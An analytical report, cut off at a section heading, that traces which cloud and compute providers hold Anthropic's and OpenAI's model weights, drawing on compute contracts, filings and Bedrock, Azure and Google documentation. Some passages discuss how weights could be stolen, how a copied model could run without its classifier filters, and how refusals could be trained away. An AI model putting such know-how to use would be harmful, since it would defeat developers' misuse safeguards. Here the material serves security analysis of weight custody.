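Computing contracts are the best public evidence of which companies have custody of frontier weights. Anthropic's contracts are unusually well documented because it announced many of them and then had to describe the largest in its registration statement.

Contracts for training matter most because a company whose machines train a model has custody of every version, including any that the developer later decides not to release, while a company that only serves the model receives the finished version around launch.

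### What a training run leaves on the host's machines

A checkpoint from which training can resume has to contain more than the weights. Under a widely used training method called Adam, the program keeps two running averages for every parameter, which help determine the next adjustment, and usually a more precise copy of the parameter as well. If each of these takes four bytes and the working weight takes two, then:

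checkpoint size = number of parameters × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes

For a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, this comes to 14.7 terabytes, seven times the size of the weights alone. If the developer kept one checkpoint a day during a 90-day run, it would end up with 90 successive versions of the model, taking up about 1,300 terabytes. Someone who copied the last checkpoint could throw away the averages and keep the 2.1 terabytes needed to run the model.

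Thousands of expensive chips can sit idle while a checkpoint is saved or loaded, so the storage has to be fast and close to them. It is usually on disks in the same data centre, under the host's control. The developer can encrypt each checkpoint, but the training machines need the decrypted weights to resume after every crash.

The working weights in the chips' memory are harder to collect. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the model and its averages need at least 147 chips, each holding less than 1% of the total. This memory also loses its contents when the power goes off, so a technician who removes a faulty chip takes no weights away. Someone would need to control the software on the whole group of machines to copy the model from memory.

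### Bare machines and managed services

How much of that software a host controls depends on what the developer rents. If the developer rents only a building with power and cooling, it can install its own machines, and the host controls little more than physical access and electricity.

A developer that rents bare machines gets whole computers and installs the operating system and all the software that runs on it. The host still owns and repairs the hardware and runs the network. It also usually controls a small management computer inside each machine, which can restart the machine or load new software onto it. With virtual machines, the host also runs the hypervisor, software that divides a physical computer among customers and can normally read the memory each customer uses. In a managed service, the host may also run the program that loads the model and answers requests.

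A developer that rents bare machines can decide who logs in, but the host still has custody of the weights. Companies rarely announce which arrangement they have chosen. They talk about "capacity", measured in gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Amazon

The evidence is clearest for Amazon. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies, for up to five gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude, and expected nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026. It said it was already using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Amazon described the new chips as being for Anthropic to "train and power" its models. The machines are in Amazon's data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon therefore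 has custody of Claude's weights during both training and serving, whatever its licence allows.

The agreement also adds machines for serving Claude in Asia and Europe, which would put copies of the weights in more countries. Some of the money pays for machines that don't hold weights, because the commitment includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processors.

Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Hindustan Times pointed out that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is nevertheless larger and covers a shorter period. In the October filing, the minimums were $114.5 billion for Google from April 2026 to July 2033 and $110 billion for Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036, which average about $1.3 billion and $0.9 billion a month. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing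 raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion. Google may therefore become the larger host, if it isn't already, although spending is not evidence of where the most important training runs take place.

Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave either contract early only if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Anthropic lost confidence in Amazon's security, it could delete its weights from Amazon's machines and train elsewhere, but it might have to keep paying Amazon about $900 million a month. Whether a security failure would count as a material breach depends on the contract's wording.

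### Google's chips, in Google's buildings and elsewhere

Anthropic (2026) announced on 6 April that it had agreed with Google and Broadcom on "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027 and mostly in the United States. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom helps develop. Anthropic had already expanded its use of TPUs in October 2025 through a deal that Cape Fear Advisors reports was for up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt of capacity.

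Anthropic said in the April announcement that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. In a post quoted by The Tech Outlook (2026), it said the new TPUs were "to train and serve frontier Claude models".

These statements identify the chips but not the host, so readers have to infer it. This used to be easy for TPUs, because Google offered them only through its own cloud. Nvidia's chips don't indicate the host, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies all rent them out.

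The Broadcom agreement also makes the use of TPUs weaker evidence of who operates the machines, because Claude could run on Google's chips in machines that Google doesn't operate. Broadcom said in a government filing, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, that Anthropic would access about 3.5 gigawatts of the new capacity "through Broadcom". Tom's Hardware describes these arrangements as five-year equipment leases with about $161.2 billion in rent, separate from Anthropic's contract with Google.

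Broadcom does not necessarily own the chips either. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reported a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* had earlier listed a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that Anthropic would keep off its balance sheet. A company set up to own chips probably has no engineers who could log in to them, so we can infer little from its ownership about who can access the weights.

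Ownership of the equipment could matter if Anthropic stopped paying. Broadcom has agreed to cover the shortfall if the equipment then sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, so the lenders evidently think they might have to sell it. The chips would lose the model weights as soon as they were unplugged, but someone would have to wipe any disks in the racks before a buyer collected the equipment.

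### Microsoft and Nvidia

Anthropic (2025) announced on 18 November that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and might contract for more, up to one gigawatt. The machines use Nvidia chips. Anthropic said it was scaling Claude on Azure to reach more business customers. It did not mention training there, and it said Amazon remained its "primary cloud provider and training partner", so the Azure machines seem intended mainly for serving Claude to customers.

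Even that does not establish that Microsoft had Claude's weights soon after the partnership was announced. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft, by then at least $44.9 billion, runs from November 2026 to May 2033. Anthropic may have used some Azure capacity earlier, but the main contract starts a year after the announcement.

Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to work together to make Claude run faster and to design future chips to suit it. Nvidia's engineers would need to know parts of Claude's architecture for this, such as the sizes of its layers and the order of its calculations, but they mostly would not need the trained weights. Anthropic did not say it would provide the weights.

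### SpaceX, a host that trains a competing model

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the site would supply more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts within the month. Anthropic wrote that this would directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which means running models for users, but did not mention training them.

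Serving a model on this scale takes many copies of its weights. If Anthropic used every chip at Colossus 1 to serve the 8-bit version of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model, at 11 chips per copy, the site could hold up to 20,000 working copies. The true number would be lower because real systems need extra memory and may run several models, but one company would have custody of all the copies.

Anthropic has exclusive access to Colossus 1 (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*), so other customers' programs should not be running beside Claude. SpaceX still owns the chips, and its filing calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements", which suggests that it also operates the machines. SpaceX disclosed that the contracts also cover capacity at a second site, Colossus II, where it was training its Grok 5 model (quoted in Willison, 2026).

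The company therefore had custody of machines for Claude while its staff were building a rival model, in one case at the same site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the same conflict of interest, but SpaceX is newer to renting out computers, so customers have had less time to test how well it keeps its own teams away from theirs.

The enlarged agreement keeps the 90-day cancellation term, but the term applies only after the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could then withdraw its weights from SpaceX more easily than from Amazon or Google.

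### Smaller hosts and capacity that does not exist yet

Anthropic has two other large contracts for Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware lists up to $44.6 billion with Nscale, running into 2033, and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, running into 2034. Both companies rent out AI machines, so they will presumably operate the ones Anthropic uses. The public terms of these contracts, and of Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave, do not specify whether Anthropic will use the machines for training or serving.

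Some of this capacity has no building yet. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract if Lambda does not lease a facility in time. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for machines it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. A contract worth tens of billions of dollars may therefore lead to no copies of the weights for a year or more.

AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, will start supplying hardware to Anthropic in 2027. The hardware will be worth more than $20 billion if Anthropic takes the full initial amount. Because this is a supply agreement, AMD need not host anything.

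### Data centres built for Anthropic

Anthropic has also begun to commission its own computing capacity under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described this as essentially setting up its own data centres so that it depends less on cloud companies that compete with it. But other companies will provide the buildings and power and manage the data centres "on an ongoing basis", and Anthropic will lease the capacity from them.

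Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Several of the landlords are known. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres with the company Fluidstack. On 10 August 2026 it helped set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will build and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie will own Theseus together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (Macquarie 2026). Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company. TeraWulf will deliver the space in 2027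 and 2028.

In these deals, "operate" could mean running only the cooling and power supply, in which case the landlord has staff in the building who may never touch Anthropic's machines. It could also mean running the computers as well, in which case the partner may control their management systems and could reach the weights. Neither Macquarie's announcement nor the published accounts of Anthropic Direct specifies which is meant, and the answer may differ from site to site.

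These sites could still be safer for Anthropic than a hyperscaler's cloud, because the landlords do not train rival models and Anthropic can specify locks, cameras and hardware before construction. But one machine may involve a landlord, a finance company that owns the chips and a contractor that repairs them, and Anthropic has to check each one.

### One model in several formats

Anthropic uses Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips for Claude, and AMD's would be a fourth family. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes "years of significant investment" in software that assigns work to different chips across different clouds. The software lets Anthropic move work to whichever machines are cheapest or available, but Anthropic can't simply copy one file to all of them.

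The versions for different chips all start from the same trained weights. Engineers first remove the running averages from the finished checkpoint, since only training needs them. They then convert the weights into a number format that the target chip handles quickly. Chips support different 8-bit or smaller formats, so the rounded values may differ slightly between versions.

Engineers then divide the weights among chips. If a model needs 21 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, it needs only 11 chips with 200 gigabytes each, so the engineers must cut the large tables of numbers in different places. They also rearrange the numbers into the order the chip reads them and prepare a separate program for each chip family. Finally, they test that each version's answers are as good as the original's.

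A thief who wanted to run the TPU version on Nvidia chips would therefore have to convert the file as well as rewrite the code. But a skilled engineer who knew the architecture could reverse the rearrangement of the numbers, though not recover any precision lost in rounding.

The different formats offer even less protection against a host. Anthropic has to give each host a version that fits that host's chips, so the host already has suitable hardware. If Anthropic's code for running the model is on the same machines, as it normally must be, the host holds everything needed for a usable copy except perhaps the keys and passwords.

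### Why capacity does not reveal the model

Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing as quoted by Tom's Hardware. It does not disclose how it divides this between training, research and serving. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimated from the accounts that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and Claude's use inside the company. Serving customers took at most 27%.

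Much of the work happens out of customers' sight, so a host that Anthropic mentioned only in connection with serving models may also run experiments or parts of training. But the largest training runs need many chips with very fast connections between them, so Anthropic could not spread one across whatever machines were free.

A host with a large contract may also lack the weights of the most capable Claude model. Researchers use computing capacity to try out many ideas on small models, prepare data and run automated tests, none of which has to involve those weights. A gigawatt contract makes it very likely that some valuable weights are on the host's machines, but it does not identify the model, and the developer can change which models it runs there at short notice.

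Hosts know more than the public does. In the filing, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers might "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much computing power it needs. A host can see how much electricity a cluster draws and how busy its network is without reading any memory, and this information could be enough to tell when a large training run has started.

### OpenAI's hosts

OpenAI at first used only Azure, but it has quickly added other hosts since January 2025. Microsoft remains one of the largest because OpenAI committed in October 2025 to spend $250 billion on Azure.

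In July 2025 OpenAI wrote that Oracle had started delivering Nvidia machines to the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, and that OpenAI was using them for early training and inference. Oracle runs the Abilene machines as part of its cloud, so the weights there are in Oracle's custody even though the project carries OpenAI's brand. The companies also planned another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity together.

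CoreWeave signed three contracts with OpenAI in 2025, worth up to $22.4 billion in total. When it announced the third in September, it said the contract would provide capacity for training OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models.

On 3 November 2025 OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract for OpenAI to use Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres. They said that OpenAI would start using the machines immediately, and that uses would include running ChatGPT and training new models. In February 2026, alongside Amazon's investment in OpenAI, they expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Like Anthropic, OpenAI will therefore need Trainium-compatible versions of any models it runs on those chips.

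Microsoft's machines were to run the model for Amazon's disputed stateful runtime. But if OpenAI used its $38 billion contract with Amazon as announced, some of OpenAI's weights were already on Amazon's hardware. Microsoft's exclusivity limited what Amazon could sell but did not keep the weights out of Amazon's data centers.

The evidence for Google is weaker. In July 2025 OpenAI added Google Cloud to its public list of suppliers that process customers' data for ChatGPT. This implies that Google's machines serve OpenAI's models, though a supplier on the list might handle only part of the service. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the chip company Cerebras to answer requests faster. OpenAI's large agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom cover the supply of chips and do not by themselves make those companies hosts of its models.

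Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave now have computing contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an intruder who gained deep access to one of these providers might reach models from both developers.

In the table, "stated" means the developer or the host has publicly named the use, sometimes as a plan. "Implied" means the known terms make the use likely, and "unknown" means they are not enough to tell.

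| Developer and host | Who operates the machines | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amazon | Amazon | Stated | Stated |
| Anthropic: Google's cloud | Google | Stated for TPUs | Stated for TPUs |
| Anthropic: TPUs leased through Broadcom | Unknown | Stated, from 2027 | Stated, from 2027 |
| Anthropic: Microsoft | Microsoft | Unknown | Implied |
| Anthropic: SpaceX, Colossus 1 | Probably SpaceX | Unknown | Stated |
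| Anthropic: SpaceX, Colossus II | Probably SpaceX | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda | Probably each host | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Fluidstack, Theseus and TeraWulf sites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | Microsoft | Stated | Stated |
| OpenAI: Oracle, Abilene | Oracle | Stated | Stated |
| OpenAI: CoreWeave | CoreWeave | Stated | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Amazon | Amazon | Stated | Stated |
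| OpenAI: Google | Google | Unknown | Implied |
| OpenAI: Cerebras | Probably Cerebras | Unknown | Stated |

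## Who runs the models sold through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure

A computing contract can show whose machines hold a model without showing who operates it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google explain in their product documentation which company processes each request, because businesses want to know who will handle their prompts before sending anything confidential. Readers can often infer from this where the weights are.

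### A request to Amazon Bedrock

Suppose a bank's software asks Claude a question through Bedrock. The request travels over an encrypted connection to an address that AWS runs. AWS checks the bank's credentials and passes the prompt to a machine that has the model loaded. That machine calculates an answer without using Anthropic's own service and sends it back.

The machine belongs to what AWS calls a Model Deployment Account. An AWS account holds computers and storage and controls who may use them. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, there is one Model Deployment Account for each developer in every AWS Region (a group of data centres in one area) where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's "inference and training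 software" in the accounts, which in programming means a full duplicate rather than a link to the original.

This passage does not mention weights, but the copied software could not produce answers without them. An AWS blog post, *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, removes most of the remaining doubt. Mantle is Bedrock's newer inference engine, which loads and runs models. AWS wrote that some services inside Mantle are "responsible for handling model weights", and that inference happens only in an account that Bedrock owns. The weights are therefore in Amazon's accounts and on Amazon's machines, along with the code that runs them.

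According to older documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account" and Bedrock had permission to call them. The current wording leaves less doubt that Amazon makes and keeps its own copy.

The arrangement keeps customers' prompts private from the developers, since Anthropic cannot enter the accounts to read them. But Anthropic also cannot inspect the machines that hold its model, read their logs or delete that copy of the model, so it has to rely on its contract and on what Amazon tells it.

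### Who at Amazon can reach the weights

Amazon says nobody can sign in to the machines, a design it calls "zero operator access". AWS wrote in the Mantle post that it had left out the tools administrators normally use to log in, including Secure Shell and serial consoles. Staff manage the system through automation and restricted interfaces, and it accepts software updates only if they have a valid signature. A security component called NitroTPM produces a signed record of the software on a machine, which other systems can check before trusting the machine.

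AWS defines that phrase in terms of customers' data, promising that no operator can read prompts or answers, but it doesn't promise the same for weights. A machine that nobody can sign in to should protect both, but the weights also exist outside the machine. A person or system has to receive the model from the developer, copy it into an account in each Region and store it until a machine loads it. The post covers the machines that answer requests, but not who could read the weights during delivery and storage.

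The employees who approve and sign software updates for Mantle could also, in principle, approve a version that writes the weights somewhere else. This would take more people and leave more traces than one administrator copying a file. The restrictions therefore protect the weights better from a rogue employee than from Amazon itself, which decides what software the machines run.

AWSInsider (2024) quoted a rare AWS statement about weights, from a company blog post about Nitro, the technology underneath Amazon's rented machines. One of Nitro's goals was that the infrastructure operator should have no ability to access customers' AI data, "such as AI model weights". This is a promise to a company that rents a machine and loads its own model. On Bedrock, Amazon's own team is both the customer and the operator, so protecting the customer from the operator does little for the developer. The missing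 sign-in tools do more to protect the developer, and encryption in use might add to that protection if it works against the owner of the hardware.

### OpenAI's models on Amazon's machines

On 28 April 2026, the day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, Amazon (2026) said OpenAI's latest models were available on Bedrock in a limited preview. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed in a wider release in June, and the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) in July. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, went on general sale there on 8 September.

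Amazon runs these models itself instead of passing requests to OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that Amazon Bedrock processes all the customer data when companies use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through Bedrock. Amazon said its agent service for OpenAI models would run "all model inference on Amazon Bedrock". In February, Microsoft and OpenAI had said Azure would host the stateless model calls resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Two months later, the models behind such a service were apparently on Amazon's machines too.

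It is harder to tell how many copies Amazon keeps. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in the Bedrock manual, lists 17 Regions from which customers can call Astra, including Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo. But Oregon is the only one where customers can keep a request's processing entirely within the Region. Otherwise Bedrock routes the request to other Regions, either within the United States or anywhere in the world, so a request from Frankfurt may run in Oregon. The page therefore shows that Oregon has working copies, and the option to route requests among US Regions suggests that at least one other Region does too.

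### A Claude service on AWS that Anthropic runs

Amazon also sells access to Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, a service that Anthropic operates. The service launched on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in with their AWS accounts and pay through their AWS bill. For each request, an AWS gateway checks the customer's credentials and obtains a signed token confirming who the customer is. The gateway then passes the token and the request to Anthropic, which runs the model.

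AWS tells customers that Anthropic processes their data "outside the AWS boundary". The boundary marks which company is responsible for the data, and the machines outside it can still belong to Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the company runs the models on AWS infrastructure, except that it might run them elsewhere for workspaces (customers' project areas) created before 18 September 2026.

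Amazon therefore has custody of Claude's weights under both Bedrock and Claude Platform. On Bedrock, Amazon's own team runs the accounts and does not give Anthropic access to them. On Claude Platform, Amazon supplies the machines, while Anthropic manages the infrastructure and presumably controls the logins. The two services use separate pools of capacity, so each needs its own working copies of the weights.

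New models usually reach Claude Platform on AWS the same day they reach Anthropic's own API, as a parity clause might require, but Bedrock has its own release schedule.

### OpenAI's models and Claude on Azure

Microsoft Foundry, the model catalogue on Azure, offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's released models and kept rights to their weights and inference code under the October 2025 terms. It has also sold them on Azure for years, so it almost certainly runs them itself. If so, its position resembles Amazon's on Bedrock, though the licence does not show whether OpenAI's staff can access the machines or which Microsoft employees can.

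Claude is not an "Azure Direct Model", according to Microsoft documentation that Meyer (2026) cited in *Clarification Need*, a question on Microsoft's help forum. Microsoft handled customers' identity and billing, and Anthropic ran the models on infrastructure it managed. In another forum question, *Data Privacy and Security for Partner Models vs Direct from Azure Models*, Sankar (2026) had assumed that partner and direct models both ran on Azure until a linked page indicated that prompts for Claude went to Claude's own service.

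At that stage Microsoft could sell Claude without holding its weights. In April, Sondre (2026) complained in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* that Claude in Foundry ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, whereas Amazon and Google ran it on their own. In the documentation Sondre quoted, Anthropic promised that it would receive no conversation data from Bedrock or Vertex AI, but did not extend that promise to Foundry.

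By June customers could choose an Azure-hosted version. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that Azure infrastructure receives requests to this version and does the computation. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* quotes Nvidia as saying that the models run on its GB300 chips. Some of Claude's weights were therefore on Microsoft's machines months before Anthropic's main Azure commitment began in November 2026.

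Microsoft stated that Anthropic operates the inference for the Azure-hosted models, processes the data and guarantees the level of service. Much like Amazon under Claude Platform, Microsoft has physical custody of the weights, but Anthropic runs the software that uses them. Whether Microsoft could still read the weights depends on how much of the software beneath Anthropic's it controls.

### One name, two locations

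The older arrangement still exists alongside the Azure-hosted one. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists 18 models, all available in a version labelled "Hosted on Anthropic". For that version, Azure handles sign-in and billing, and Anthropic runs the model on what it calls its own infrastructure. Only seven of the models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, can also run on Azure.

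That label does not identify the host. Anthropic rents most of its machines, so a request a customer sends to Microsoft could run on a chip owned by Amazon, Google or SpaceX.

Customers choose between the versions in a menu called "Model version". If they switch within the same Foundry resource, the web address and login details stay the same. A request to "Claude Opus 5.5 on Azure" may therefore go to a copy of the weights on Microsoft's machines or to Anthropic's service, and customers can't tell which from the model's name or address. This also means that a list of the models a cloud company sells doesn't show which weights it holds. A customer might notice the difference from an error message, because the Azure-hosted version rejects requests that ask Claude to execute code, which the Anthropic-hosted version accepts.

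The same uncertainty affects Microsoft's own products. HubSite 365's *Anthropic Claude in Microsoft 365, Azure* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reported that Claude had become part of Microsoft 365 Copilot and that Anthropic would act as a subprocessor for Microsoft from 7 January. A subprocessor handles data for a company that is itself handling it for someone else, which would fit Microsoft sending requests on to Anthropic. The summary also claimed that the models ran on Azure infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile, at least for Foundry, with the Microsoft and Anthropic documentation that customers quoted in April. Copilot is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft held Claude's weights at the start of the year.

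### Google's two versions of Claude

Google has renamed Vertex AI, which is now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* noted. Google Cloud customers can also choose between two versions of Claude, and the names make the difference clearer here.

In the version covered by Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, requests go to an Agent Platform address. Google Cloud describes Claude there as a managed API, so customers do not have to set up machines. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* identifies Google as the data processor, the same role AWS has on Bedrock. This, together with the promise that Anthropic receives no conversation data, makes it likely that Google holds and runs a copy of the weights.

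The phrase "Google managed" is much less specific than Amazon's description of Bedrock. It does not establish whose account contains the files, whether Anthropic's engineers can access the machines or who has the encryption keys. Google Cloud offers Claude from endpoints in individual regions, which suggests that the weights are in several places, because a region that processes a prompt itself must have the model loaded there.

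Anthropic also mentions an "Anthropic managed offering" on Google Cloud, and quotes a customer that uses the ordinary Claude API while keeping billing and access with Google. The offering seems to be the counterpart of Claude Platform on AWS, but it could run on Google's machines or on others that Anthropic rents.

The services differ as follows. "Probably" marks an inference from the companies' descriptions or contracts.

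| Service | Who operates the model | Whose machines | What the cloud company holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Copies in accounts the developer cannot enter |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon; possibly others for older workspaces | Custody of machines that Anthropic manages |
| OpenAI models sold by Microsoft on Azure | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably copies that it runs itself |
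| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Custody of machines on which Anthropic runs Claude |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Unknown | Needs no copy |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Probably Google | Probably Google | Probably copies that it runs itself |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why the path of a prompt can mislead

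The cloud companies wrote this documentation to reassure customers about their data, and it seldom mentions weights. A dispute over Bedrock showed that different parties can hold the prompts and the weights.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, arrived on Bedrock on 9 June 2026. To use them, customers had to agree to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days and have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that no earlier Bedrock model had required this. AWS blocked requests from anyone who had not opted in.

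Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the data would be. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote that on Bedrock the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thought both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data on Amazon's storage.

Anthropic still lists AWS as the operator of everything behind Bedrock, so Amazon probably continued to run the models after the handling of prompts changed in June. It probably gave Anthropic access to what customers typed instead of forwarding requests to Anthropic the way Foundry did. AWS has since changed the rule for Fable. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic itself for up to 30 days, has its own staff review suspicious cases and does not share the data with Anthropic.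 Neither change is likely to have moved the weights.

Published accounts also differ on where flagged content goes in the Azure-hosted version of Claude. InfoQ (2026) understood Microsoft's documentation to mean that content flagged by automatic safeguards could leave Azure for Anthropic to review, but Anthropic says it stores that content on Azure. Again, the difference does not affect where the model runs.

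Customers' concern about their data does affect how many copies of the weights exist, though. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry because Microsoft offered no European processing zone for it. If Anthropic and Microsoft create such a zone to win these customers, they will have to put the weights on machines in Europe.

Much of the documentation also relies on the privacy-law term "data processor", which means a company that handles personal data on someone else's behalf. The term does not establish who has the administrator password for a machine or the key to a file of weights. Even a precise description can go out of date, since Anthropic warns customers of Claude Platform on AWS that the underlying services might change without notice.

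### GPT-6 Astra: restricted customers, unrestricted host

A developer has the strongest reason to keep its most dangerous models to itself, so these models are a good test of how far it trusts its partners. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework, and the model was on sale through Amazon one week later.

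AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that Bedrock's inference engine runs the model. OpenAI must therefore have supplied the weights by 8 September, and probably earlier, because Amazon's engineers needed time to load and test them. Any conditions OpenAI attached to a Critical model did not stop it from placing a copy with Amazon.

OpenAI also gave up some of its ability to see how people use the model. Customers can use Astra on Bedrock without sharing data with OpenAI. When automatic classifiers flag a request, AWS stores it for up to 30 days and does not pass it on. OpenAI therefore relies on Amazon both to guard the weights and to detect misuse.

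According to OpenAI, the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. This limits customers, but may not limit someone who has the weights. If separate classifiers block the requests, a thief who copied only the weights could run the model without them. If OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse, someone with the weights might be able to train it to stop refusing.

Amazon also hosts models that OpenAI restricts more tightly. Since 11 August, eligible customers have been able to use two cybersecurity services on Bedrock. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, and Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Customers enrol through OpenAI or their AWS account team. Amazon said its own security teams were already using both services. The restrictions limit which customers may send requests but do not prevent Amazon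 from running the models on its own machines.

### Mythos: a copy at Amazon, a forwarding service at Microsoft

Anthropic has not given every partner the same role in serving its most capable models. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, that model is available on Bedrock in a limited preview, only in Northern Virginia, and customers must agree to share their data with Anthropic. Amazon probably received the weights before the model was announced, because Bedrock runs models that developers have delivered to it and AWS announced this one on the same day as Anthropic.

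On Azure, by contrast, every Mythos and Fable model is available only in the Anthropic-hosted version. When version 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) labelled Fable 5.2 "Hosted on Anthropic" and told customers who wanted Mythos 5.2 to ask their account team whether they qualified. Microsoft can sell both models without holding their weights.

Several older and weaker models, such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, are also available through Foundry only in the Anthropic-hosted version, so security cannot explain every case. These restrictions therefore don't show that Anthropic trusts Amazon more than Microsoft. Anthropic may have put its effort into a few models that many customers use, or it may not have had enough Azure capacity for the largest ones.

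The strict limits on Mythos also protect its weights less than they seem to. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations must pass a verification programme to use Mythos. On Foundry, an older Opus model answers when the safeguards block a question to Fable, which suggests that at least some of the safeguards are filters around the model and not part of its weights.

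A host that runs Fable therefore probably also has the weights of Mythos, even if none of its customers are allowed to use Mythos. Offering Mythos 5 only in Northern Virginia would do little to limit the spread of its weights if Bedrock served Fable 5 from other Regions.

Google offers Fable 5.2 on the Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*. If Google runs that version itself, it holds Mythos-class weights. Amazon almost certainly holds such weights. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that AWS offered both 5.2 models on Bedrock and on Claude Platform from launch day. Anthropic's list for Claude Platform includes Fable 5.2 but not Mythos, so the report may be wrong about that service. This makes little difference to who holds the weights, because offering the model under either name would put them on the same machines.

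### Government regions and customers' own premises

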